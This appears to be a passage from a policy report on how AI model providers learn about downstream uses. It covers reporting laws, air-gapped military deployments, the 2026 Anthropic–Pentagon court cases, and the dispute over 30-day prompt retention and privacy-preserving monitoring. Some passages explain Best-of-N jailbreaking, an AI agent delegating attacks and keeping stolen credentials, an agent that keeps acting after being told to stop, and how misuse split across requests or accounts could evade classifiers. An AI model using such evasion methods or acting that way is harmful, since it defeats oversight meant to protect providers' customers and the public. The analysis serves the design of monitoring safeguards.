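State laws on automated decisions come closer to the insurer's situation, but they require disclosures to parties other than the provider. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 and before lawmakers postponed it, required developers to give deployers documentation, and deployers to tell the attorney general if a system had discriminated. A developer that received a "credible report" of discrimination from a deployer had to warn the attorney general and its other known deployers. The law did not require the deployer to send that report to the developer.

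From January 2027, California's privacy rules require businesses to notify people affected by significant automated decisions, not including decisions about insurance. Illinois requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. Neither state requires businesses to report this use to the model's provider.

In a model bulletin that about half the states have adopted, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners tells insurers to keep a written programme for their AI systems, including those bought from vendors and those that handle claims. A state regulator can ask to see the programme, but the foundation model provider has no such right.

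In Congress, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, none of them law by December 4. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would rely on evaluations without setting binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
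- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

None of these measures would require an integrator to report to a provider. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act might lead to such reports indirectly, because a developer that could be sued over a customer's agent would want to know what the agent does and might ask for that information in its contracts.

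### The case for a duty to report

The best argument for such a duty is that a provider could find faults that no single customer would recognise. Suppose a new model version misreads one repair estimate in 5,000, and 50 vendors each process 10,000 estimates a month. Each vendor would have about two errors a month and could easily blame them on bad scans. If the vendors noticed and reported them all, the provider would have about 100 similar errors a month to investigate.

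A provider could also warn the customers affected by a fault, and find out which hospitals needed more time before it retired a model. It might enforce its human review rules a little better, though a customer that skips the reviews may also lie on the form.

Customers have good reasons to object to reporting their use. A customer's list of uses shows which products it is developing, and its provider may sell competing ones. Anthropic sells its own coding and office tools, and it cut Windsurf's access to its models because a rival planned to buy Windsurf. Information about how much a customer depends on its provider is even more sensitive, since a provider that knew the customer would need six months to leave could charge it more.

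The time spent reporting is a smaller problem for large companies. If a bank had 200 uses of AI and spent three hours a year describing each, it would need 600 hours, about a third of one employee's working year. Even a short form would be more of a nuisance for a five-person vendor.

A duty to report incidents to the model provider would be easier to defend than a duty to register every use. From December 2027, the vendor of a high-risk Annex III system will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. Sending the model provider a shorter copy, without customers' names, would add little work. A vendor that used a router could send the copy through the router. The provider would learn of some failures, but not of critical uses that had not yet gone wrong.

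### Reporting to a regulator instead

A regulator could hold information that customers do not want their provider to have. Schnurr suggests a similar arrangement for suppliers' secrets, which regulators or trusted private companies could check without passing them on. The same method could protect integrators. If a provider found a fault, it would warn the regulator, which would forward the warning to the companies that used the model.

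The EU's AI Act already contains parts of this. Deployers will have to assess how certain high-risk systems, including those that price health insurance, affect people's fundamental rights before using them. The assessment covers how they will use the system, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the authorities of the results. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until January 15, 2027, and that the duty starts in December 2027. The Act also sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, where system providers describe each system's purpose. The database has no specific field for the underlying model. Adding one would let a regulator find every listed system built on a faulty version of a model.

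Financial law requires firms to record more about their dependence on suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and most insurers to keep a register of their contracts for digital services and make it available to supervisors. For services that support critical or important functions, the register also covers important subcontractors, how easily the firm could replace the supplier, and what would happen if the service stopped. DORA could therefore cover the home insurer's claims tool, which the AI Act's high-risk rules do not, and the register entry might name the model's provider.

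An insurer can list in its DORA register only the subcontractors it knows about, and it may not know which model its vendor uses. DORA does not cover hospitals or water companies. A central list of critical uses would also be valuable to attackers, and a regulator might take days to forward an urgent warning. A provider could not use the register to enforce its own policy, because the supervisor does not have to show the provider the entry.

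## Classified and air-gapped deployments, 2024–2026

Some military and intelligence agencies run models on networks that the provider cannot reach, so they can hide how they use them. Companies rarely describe these arrangements in detail. But in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over one of them, and Anthropic's executives explained in sworn declarations how little the company could see.

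### Degrees of isolation

The mildest form of isolation is a separate cloud region for government customers, such as AWS GovCloud. AWS runs the machines there, adds new models over its own network, and can stop serving a model if the model provider asks. What the model provider sees depends on its terms with AWS, as in the commercial cloud.

An air-gapped cloud has no connection to the provider or the public internet. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on one for US intelligence agencies. Since 2025 Google has offered Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, hardware and software that can run in a customer's own building without contacting Google. Somebody has to bring each new model in, for example on a disk, and no prompts go back to the provider. Security-cleared employees of the cloud company may still operate the machines, so that company can know things that the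 model provider does not.

A customer can also run a proprietary model on its own servers. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere license models for companies to run in-house. These providers may receive no more traffic than Alibaba gets from Airbnb's copies of Qwen. But they know who the customer is because they signed a contract with it, and they probably learned something about its plans while negotiating.

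| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the logs | How updates arrive | Can the provider switch the model off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government cloud region | The cloud company | The customer, and the cloud company as its terms allow | Over the cloud company's network | Only through the cloud company |
| Air-gapped cloud, such as Microsoft's or Google's | The cloud company or the customer, inside the isolated network | The customer and any cleared staff who run the service | Somebody brings each version in | Not remotely |
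| Customer's own servers, as with Mistral, Cohere or OpenAI at Los Alamos | The customer | The customer | The customer installs a new version | Not remotely, unless the customer keeps a connection open |
| Claude on Pentagon systems | The Pentagon or its contractors | Not Anthropic | A newly trained model replaces the old one after testing | No |

A provider could limit a disconnected copy in advance, for instance with a licence that expires after a year. The provider would then have to persuade the customer that the model wouldn't stop during an emergency.

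Isolation also slows warnings and repairs. Suppose Anthropic finds that one version of Claude confuses two similar place names in Arabic. It can tell the Pentagon's suppliers the same day, but it cannot find out which analysts have used Claude to translate reports about either place. A corrected model would have to pass the Pentagon's tests before it replaced the old one. Until then, only the Pentagon could decide whether its analysts should stop using Claude.

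### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

Claude Gov is Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026).

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, automated safeguards and a usage policy. The automated safeguards are much weaker on Claude Gov, where they record a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts.

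Lin called the third layer, the usage policy, "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The policy was looser than the one for commercial customers, and by January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

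Once Claude was running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic could not access it, change it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch a model the way it could patch ordinary software. It has to train a new one, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test without Anthropic's supervision before the Pentagon uses it.

These facts come mostly from Anthropic's executives, who had an interest in showing that the company could not interfere. But the Pentagon was well placed to produce contrary evidence about its own systems and produced none, and Lin treated the facts as undisputed.

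Training is the only layer that can still change what the model does without a connection. If Anthropic trained a model to refuse surveillance work, it would still refuse on an isolated network. But training is a poor way to enforce the two bans. An analyst who asks Claude to summarise one American's phone records may have a warrant. The same request becomes part of mass surveillance if a program repeats it for millions of people, and a single request doesn't show how many others there are.

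The Pentagon could in theory send Anthropic a monthly count of high risk scores without revealing any prompts. Anthropic might then learn that something was wrong, but it would have to ask the Pentagon what the problem was.

### Two uses that Anthropic heard about

Anthropic did hear about some government uses. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Lin's order does not identify who told Anthropic, but users tend to notice refusals and complain about them. If Claude had answered every prompt, Anthropic might have had no reason to look into the CDC's use.

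The other case concerned the military raid of January 3, 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes extensively from a later appeals court opinion, describes press reports that Anthropic had put into evidence. According to those reports, Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

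The record in San Francisco was less detailed. It described an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier but did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the ethics of the operation or something else. The Pentagon identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use of Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

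The question still harmed Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that it "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. A provider that expects this reaction will probably ask its customers fewer questions.

Outsiders are also less likely to help a provider discover misuse of a classified system. Consumer researchers exposed problems with FoloToy's teddy bear by buying one and talking to it, but they cannot buy a classified system. An employee who tells Anthropic about such a system may be committing a crime. The employee could lawfully complain to an inspector general or Congress, but neither would have to tell Anthropic.

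### The demand for "all lawful uses"

For a long time the Pentagon seemed content with the two bans. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

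Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The two sides also discussed exceptions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. Such a call would have given Anthropic a rare chance to learn how the Pentagon was using Claude, but a commander under attack might have had to call Anthropic before letting Claude choose targets. Michael described this as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

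On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

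Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March the Pentagon told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It based the formal designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

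### The San Francisco ruling

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the designation under section 3252, which lets the Secretary exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin read the law as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

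The government had also changed its account of the danger. In his March 2 memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason to single the company out.

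Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given it no notice or chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had asserted that milder measures would not work, but nothing in the record showed that the Pentagon had considered any.

The government had not behaved as if Anthropic were dangerous, either. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

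### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A federal appeals court in Washington reviews decisions made under it, and in April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of court cases, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

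Two of the three judges signalled doubts at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion of Claude on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

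The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas's conclusion in the majority opinion that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A supplier with good intentions can therefore be a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic objected that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". For example, if planners on a Pentagon network now use Claude to help choose targets, Anthropic cannot change that copy, but it could train the next version to refuse. The Pentagon would then have to accept the refusals, keep an ageing model or find another supplier.

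The two courts disagree little about the technology. Lin relied on the Pentagon's power to test each model and decide when to deploy it. Testing might well reveal that a new version refuses to choose targets, but it would not give the Pentagon a version that would choose them. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

In the majority's view, however, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of its views on AI regulation. The majority also found that the lack of advance notice made no difference, because Anthropic later put its case to Hegseth and failed to persuade him.

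The reasoning could apply to any provider, because all of them decide how to train their next model. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Because the Act lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", Henderson read it as meaning deliberate and deceptive subversion, which would not include a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

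On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force.

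### What the two bans were worth

The bans could still influence what the Pentagon did, even though Anthropic could not monitor compliance. A Pentagon lawyer could tell a unit that its plan would breach the contract. If a banned use leaked, Anthropic could point to the clause and refuse to supply the next model. The Pentagon evidently thought the wording mattered, since it was willing to lose a model that Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities" rather than accept the bans. It may have objected partly on principle, because it did not want a supplier to set any limits at all.

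But Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was obeying the bans. Nothing in Lin's order suggests that the Pentagon broke either ban, but if it had, Anthropic would probably have had no evidence. Anthropic also could not have responded to a breach by cutting off the Pentagon's access, as it did with OpenAI's, because it could not shut down the copies already in use.

The Pentagon's wish to avoid a supplier's conditions is reasonable, because a customer that depends heavily on a model has more to lose from a rule that the provider might change or reinterpret. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A hospital might feel the same about a supplier that could decide, during a flu epidemic, that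 its next model would no longer sort patients by urgency.

That does not justify calling the supplier a danger to national security. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The Pentagon could have replaced Claude under ordinary purchasing rules, and it could have required a long handover period in the next contract to protect itself against a sudden change of policy.

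Other providers now have a strong reason to accept "all lawful uses". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the Pentagon was cutting ties with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". Amodei runs a rival company, so his criticism is weak evidence about the safeguard. But any safeguard on an isolated network, like Claude Gov's risk scores, only works if someone with the authority to act sees the results.

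Some buyers also seem not to have known how much they depended on Claude when they were ordered to stop using it. On March 2 the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Trade associations told Lin that contractors had built work done with Claude into their products and had no clear guidance on what to do. The Pentagon did not check how each of its main contractors used Claude before excluding it, and the majority in Washington accepted that checking would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

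More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the government's actions. Some may have told the company more about their government work than it could have learned from their accounts. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor can follow that advice only if it knows which of its suppliers' tools run on Claude.

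## The dispute over 30-day retention, June to December 2026

Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or make the Pentagon share them, but it had more leverage over its commercial customers. On June 9, 2026, it began requiring 30-day storage of prompts and outputs for anyone using its most capable models, including customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Many objected, and within three months OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced ways to search stored content for misuse without letting their staff read it.

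### The rule of June 9

The rule applies to the models Anthropic calls Mythos-class, on every platform that offers them. At first these were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* now also lists versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. Other Claude models keep their earlier terms, so the vendor of the claims tool could avoid the rule by staying with Claude Opus 4.8.

Most customers who bought directly from Anthropic noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their content for 30 days. The rule affected customers with ZDR, whether they bought from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode their existing ZDR agreements.

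Anthropic promised to use the stored content only for safety and not to train models on it, CMOtech UK reported. According to Anthropic's original help page, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, employees could read a conversation only if Anthropic's systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations with tools that prevented copying, and each access was recorded in a log they could not alter. Anthropic would delete the content after 30 days unless the law or a safety investigation required keeping it longer. Under the current version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, an automated flag is enough to prevent deletion, which seems a weaker requirement than an investigation.

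### Why Anthropic wanted to link requests

A classifier that checks each request separately can miss an attack that is spread over many of them. One of Anthropic's examples is Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had a 1% chance of working, 300 of them would give the attacker a chance of

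1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This example isn't the strongest argument for the rule, though, because Anthropic's classifiers would presumably flag many of the failed attempts, and Anthropic could already retain flagged sessions from ZDR customers.

Its other examples, espionage and data extortion, are more convincing because each request in such a campaign might also come from an honest engineer. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations, taken from Anthropic's September threat report. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

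Weak evidence can add up quickly if someone is able to add it up. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 100,000, and the account sends a series of requests that are each 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary customer. After n requests, the odds are

(1 ÷ 100,000) × 1.2ⁿ.

One request hardly changes the odds, but eighty raise them to about 22 to 1. In practice the evidence would accumulate more slowly, because one customer's requests tend to resemble each other and so are not independent.

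A fair objection to the rule is that a provider could keep a running score like this without storing any text. But the meaning of the fortieth request may depend on the twelfth, which a provider that kept only scores could not reread. Nor could it rescore old requests when it learns of a new kind of attack. Anthropic adds that some misuse involves stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring an account's traffic for abnormal behaviour.

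All this supports storing content for some period, but not for 30 days in particular. A week of storage might be enough to catch an attacker who works quickly, while 30 days would not cover an attack spread over two months.

### Two different rules on Amazon Bedrock

On Bedrock, the rule conflicted with AWS's promise that model providers would not receive customers' content. Bedrock customers choose a data retention mode for an account or project. In June, AWS accepted only the "provider_data_share" mode for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By choosing it, customers instructed AWS to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which would keep them for up to 30 days. AWS blocked requests from accounts set to zero retention. In its launch post, AWS warned that customers' data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

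But Anthropic had told customers, on a June help page written before the launch, that retained Bedrock data "stays in your AWS environment". AWS's account is more reliable on what customers agreed to, because AWS ran the setting, but it does not prove that Anthropic ever received their content. Anthropic had little time to receive any in June, because the government-ordered shutdown began three days after launch.

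AWS then changed the arrangement. In its current documentation, AWS calls provider_data_share a legacy setting and says that AWS does not share content with model providers. Customers must now use a mode called "aws_review" to access the Fable models. In this mode, AWS keeps their content for up to 30 days, and AWS employees may review it.

AWS made the switch between mid-June and September 1. By then it was launching Fable 5.1 with aws_review as the required mode, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of AWS's launch post. AWS's documentation doesn't give a date or a reason for the switch. Customer complaints are the most likely explanation, because the new mode removes the part of the rule that Bedrock customers disliked most, but the evidence is circumstantial.

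Customers who chose the old setting in June don't have to change it. AWS treats it as a broader permission that includes review by AWS. These customers have therefore still agreed to share content with Anthropic, though AWS does not currently use that permission. AWS recommends switching, which is the more cautious choice.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated systems search all stored Fable traffic for abuse after the model has answered, and AWS employees may read what classifiers flag. For OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, so it cannot go back to a conversation that looked harmless at the time, as it can with Fable.

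AWS may also email customers to ask how they are using Bedrock, and may suspend those that don't reply. Under Anthropic's rule, AWS rather than Anthropic now keeps a month of Bedrock content. If an attacker sends half their requests through Bedrock and half through Anthropic's own API, each company has a record of only half of them.

### What customers objected to

InfoQ collected some of the first complaints. Chris Farris, of Securosis, argued that Bedrock's value was that it separated companies from model providers. Without that separation, Farris wrote, it "is first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". A company that accepted the June terms would have had to add Anthropic to its list of firms that handle personal data for it, amend contracts and review its legal basis for each use.

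One German user called the rule a "deal breaker". Another user, who handled health data, had signed an agreement with AWS, as US health privacy law requires, but had none with Anthropic. Farris also worried that US authorities could demand European data from Anthropic. That concern is reasonable, but keeping the data with AWS would not remove it, because AWS is also an American company.

Critics also objected to how AWS introduced the setting. It became available the same minute as the models, with no warning to security teams. Companies could block it across their organisation, but AWS explained how only in a subsection of its documentation. Bedrock also recorded changes to the setting under a different label from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a bank's monitoring software might have missed an engineer turning on data sharing to try the new model.

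A critic and a few anonymous Reddit users are weak evidence of how customers in general felt. Anthropic provided better evidence on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which acknowledged that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention. A company that starts storing data with another firm may have to notify all its customers. Some companies also handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may read.

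Anthropic was therefore losing at least some business it wanted. Mentat's anonymous post *Zero, with an asterisk* reports that Microsoft, which sells Claude through Foundry, told its employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI offered an alternative on August 19. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) contrasted the company's plans with those of unnamed competitors that required customers to accept retention. But OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, such as when people repeatedly probe safeguards or coordinate across accounts, or when an agent keeps acting after someone has told it to stop.

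With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's existing safeguards still check each request individually. For ZDR customers, prompts and outputs stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores them, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both cases, automated systems search related interactions for patterns of misuse.

If they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity, which it uses to decide whether to restrict the customer's access. Even then, OpenAI's staff cannot read the content. To appeal, the customer can check its own records and choose what to show OpenAI. The existing exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse still applies.

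OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August, and planned to start a wider rollout and publish a technical paper in September.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning to let companies keep the required data in their own cloud accounts (cited in Popular AI, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*). Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, together with Fable 5.1. It had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

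An EFS customer can store its prompts and outputs in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of this content for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic's announcement does not give the length of the window.

When the systems find something suspicious, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect it from storage or feed it into the software the team already uses to track security alerts. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations itself. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read those conversations.

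Either Anthropic or the cloud company runs the searches, depending on where the customer buys Claude. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, among the supporters. Under the arrangement the bank described, it keeps the logs and keys while "Anthropic operates the detection". On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the detection instead, and the data never leaves its environment.

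| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With the customer; storage at OpenAI in development | The customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, for content stored at OpenAI | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What automated systems look for | Patterns of serious misuse, and agents that exceed their authority | The same, including cyber and biological weapons work and stolen credentials |
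| Who receives alerts | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Who may read the content | The customer, and OpenAI only if the customer shares it | The customer |
| Progress | Early tests in August; wider rollout planned from September | Public beta since late November |

Anthropic has not described receiving any signal from EFS, but it may receive one. Where Anthropic runs the searches, its systems create the alerts and could easily count them. It also still has other sources of information. When it announced temporary ZDR for customers waiting for EFS, it said its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems would continue to apply to all their traffic, and that it might withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. On Bedrock, AWS runs the searches, and Anthropic may learn nothing from them.

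### How far EFS had spread by December

*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The next day, *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that the first customers had Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets companies store this data themselves. The EFS beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Anthropic has promised support for Microsoft Foundry soon.

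Customers have to apply for EFS and be eligible, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that filling in the form does not guarantee access. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage.

Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications. AWS set this exemption to end on Bedrock on December 31, 2026. The vendor of the claims tool would not qualify on those terms because it sells the tool to insurers. However, Anthropic has let certain products built on Claude extend ZDR to their eligible business customers.

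The exemption weakens Anthropic's case that it needs to store content for a month when customers use its strongest models. From September, Anthropic let some of the world's largest companies use those models without storing their content. It may have judged, reasonably, that a bank it had met and vetted was a much smaller risk than an unknown account. But if so, it was relying on knowing the customer, which it could also have done in June.

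EFS also does not restore the original meaning of ZDR. Popular AI points out that deciding where a mandatory copy is kept is different from deciding whether it exists. A law firm using EFS can choose who keeps the copy, but someone has to keep one, so the risks of theft and court orders remain.

### Acting on an alert that nobody at the provider can read

Suppose a bank pays a team to attack its network, and the team uses a model to find weaknesses. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the monitoring reports severe offensive cyber activity. It could be the team, or a thief using one of the bank's API keys. OpenAI would receive the same category and severity in both cases. Suspending the whole account might also stop the bank's fraud checks, but waiting until Monday would give a thief more than a day to work.

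The bank can tell the difference in minutes by asking whether anyone on its team is working. It can also revoke a single key and leave the fraud checks running. Sending the alert to the customer therefore makes sense for stolen keys, if someone is awake to read it. It also makes sense when an agent breaks into a database its owner never meant it to touch, because the owner wants to stop it.

OpenAI can still act on a signal without reading anything. It could give the customer a deadline to respond, shorter for more severe alerts, and restrict access if the customer missed the deadline. False alarms would be harder to correct than they are now, because the customer decides which records to show and could leave out or rewrite the worst ones. A provider could guard against this by keeping a hash of every request, which would no longer match if anyone changed the text. OpenAI did not mention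 such a check in its announcement.

### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer is a poor safeguard if the customer's managers are behind the misuse. They could ignore the alerts, or use them to learn which of their methods were detected and try others. OpenAI would at least receive each alert's category and severity, and could cut the customer off after repeated alerts.

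Without such a signal, Anthropic would have to rely on its real-time classifiers, which check requests one at a time. A dishonest company could evade them by splitting its work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule to catch this kind of misuse. Its main protection would then be the eligibility check. A large bank is unlikely to run an espionage campaign, but if EFS were opened to small software companies with clients of their own, Anthropic would need a stricter check or a clearer signal.

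Separate storage also makes it harder to connect requests from different customers. An attacker with keys stolen from five companies could split the 80 suspicious requests in the earlier example evenly, sending 16 through each company's account. The odds for each account would stay below 1 in 5,000. Someone would have to compare all five companies' logs to see the whole series, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether its automated systems may combine content from different customers.

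### Whether outsiders can check the design

Customers can verify part of the arrangement themselves. Their own audit logs should record each time the provider's system opened a stored conversation, and customers can withdraw the key. But the model has to receive every prompt in readable form to answer it, so the provider also has a temporary readable copy. Encrypting the stored copy does not prove that the provider deleted the temporary one, or that the monitoring software sends out only the category and severity. To verify those things, customers need an independent audit of the running software, or hardware that can certify which program it is running.

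The companies that advised Anthropic had good reason to examine how it would protect their data, but less reason to test whether EFS catches determined attackers, particularly those inside a customer's own management. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot judge how much storing the content improves safety.

### What the monitoring does not look for

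Both systems look for serious misuse, and neither company says its system identifies a customer's purpose or how much the customer depends on the model. If the claims tool ran on Fable 5.2 with EFS, its vendor's storage might hold thousands of refusals that no adjuster had read. There would be no reason for the automated search to raise an alert, because the tool would be doing what its vendor intended. Any alert would go to the vendor, which already knows what the tool is for.

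Under the ordinary 30-day rule, Anthropic holds the content itself when customers buy directly, and could often work out from it what they use Claude for. But it has promised to use the content only for safety. A search for hospitals and power grids that rely on Claude might count as safety work, though many customers would probably say they had agreed to something narrower.

The same design could help with the rules on human review, which a provider cannot check from traffic. The vendor could store the insurer's records of who read each claim refusal, and for how long, next to the model's outputs. An automated check could compare the two and send Anthropic a monthly count of refusals that no one reviewed, without sharing the claims themselves. This would depend on the insurer supplying honest records, which would show its adjusters clicking through refusals in two seconds.
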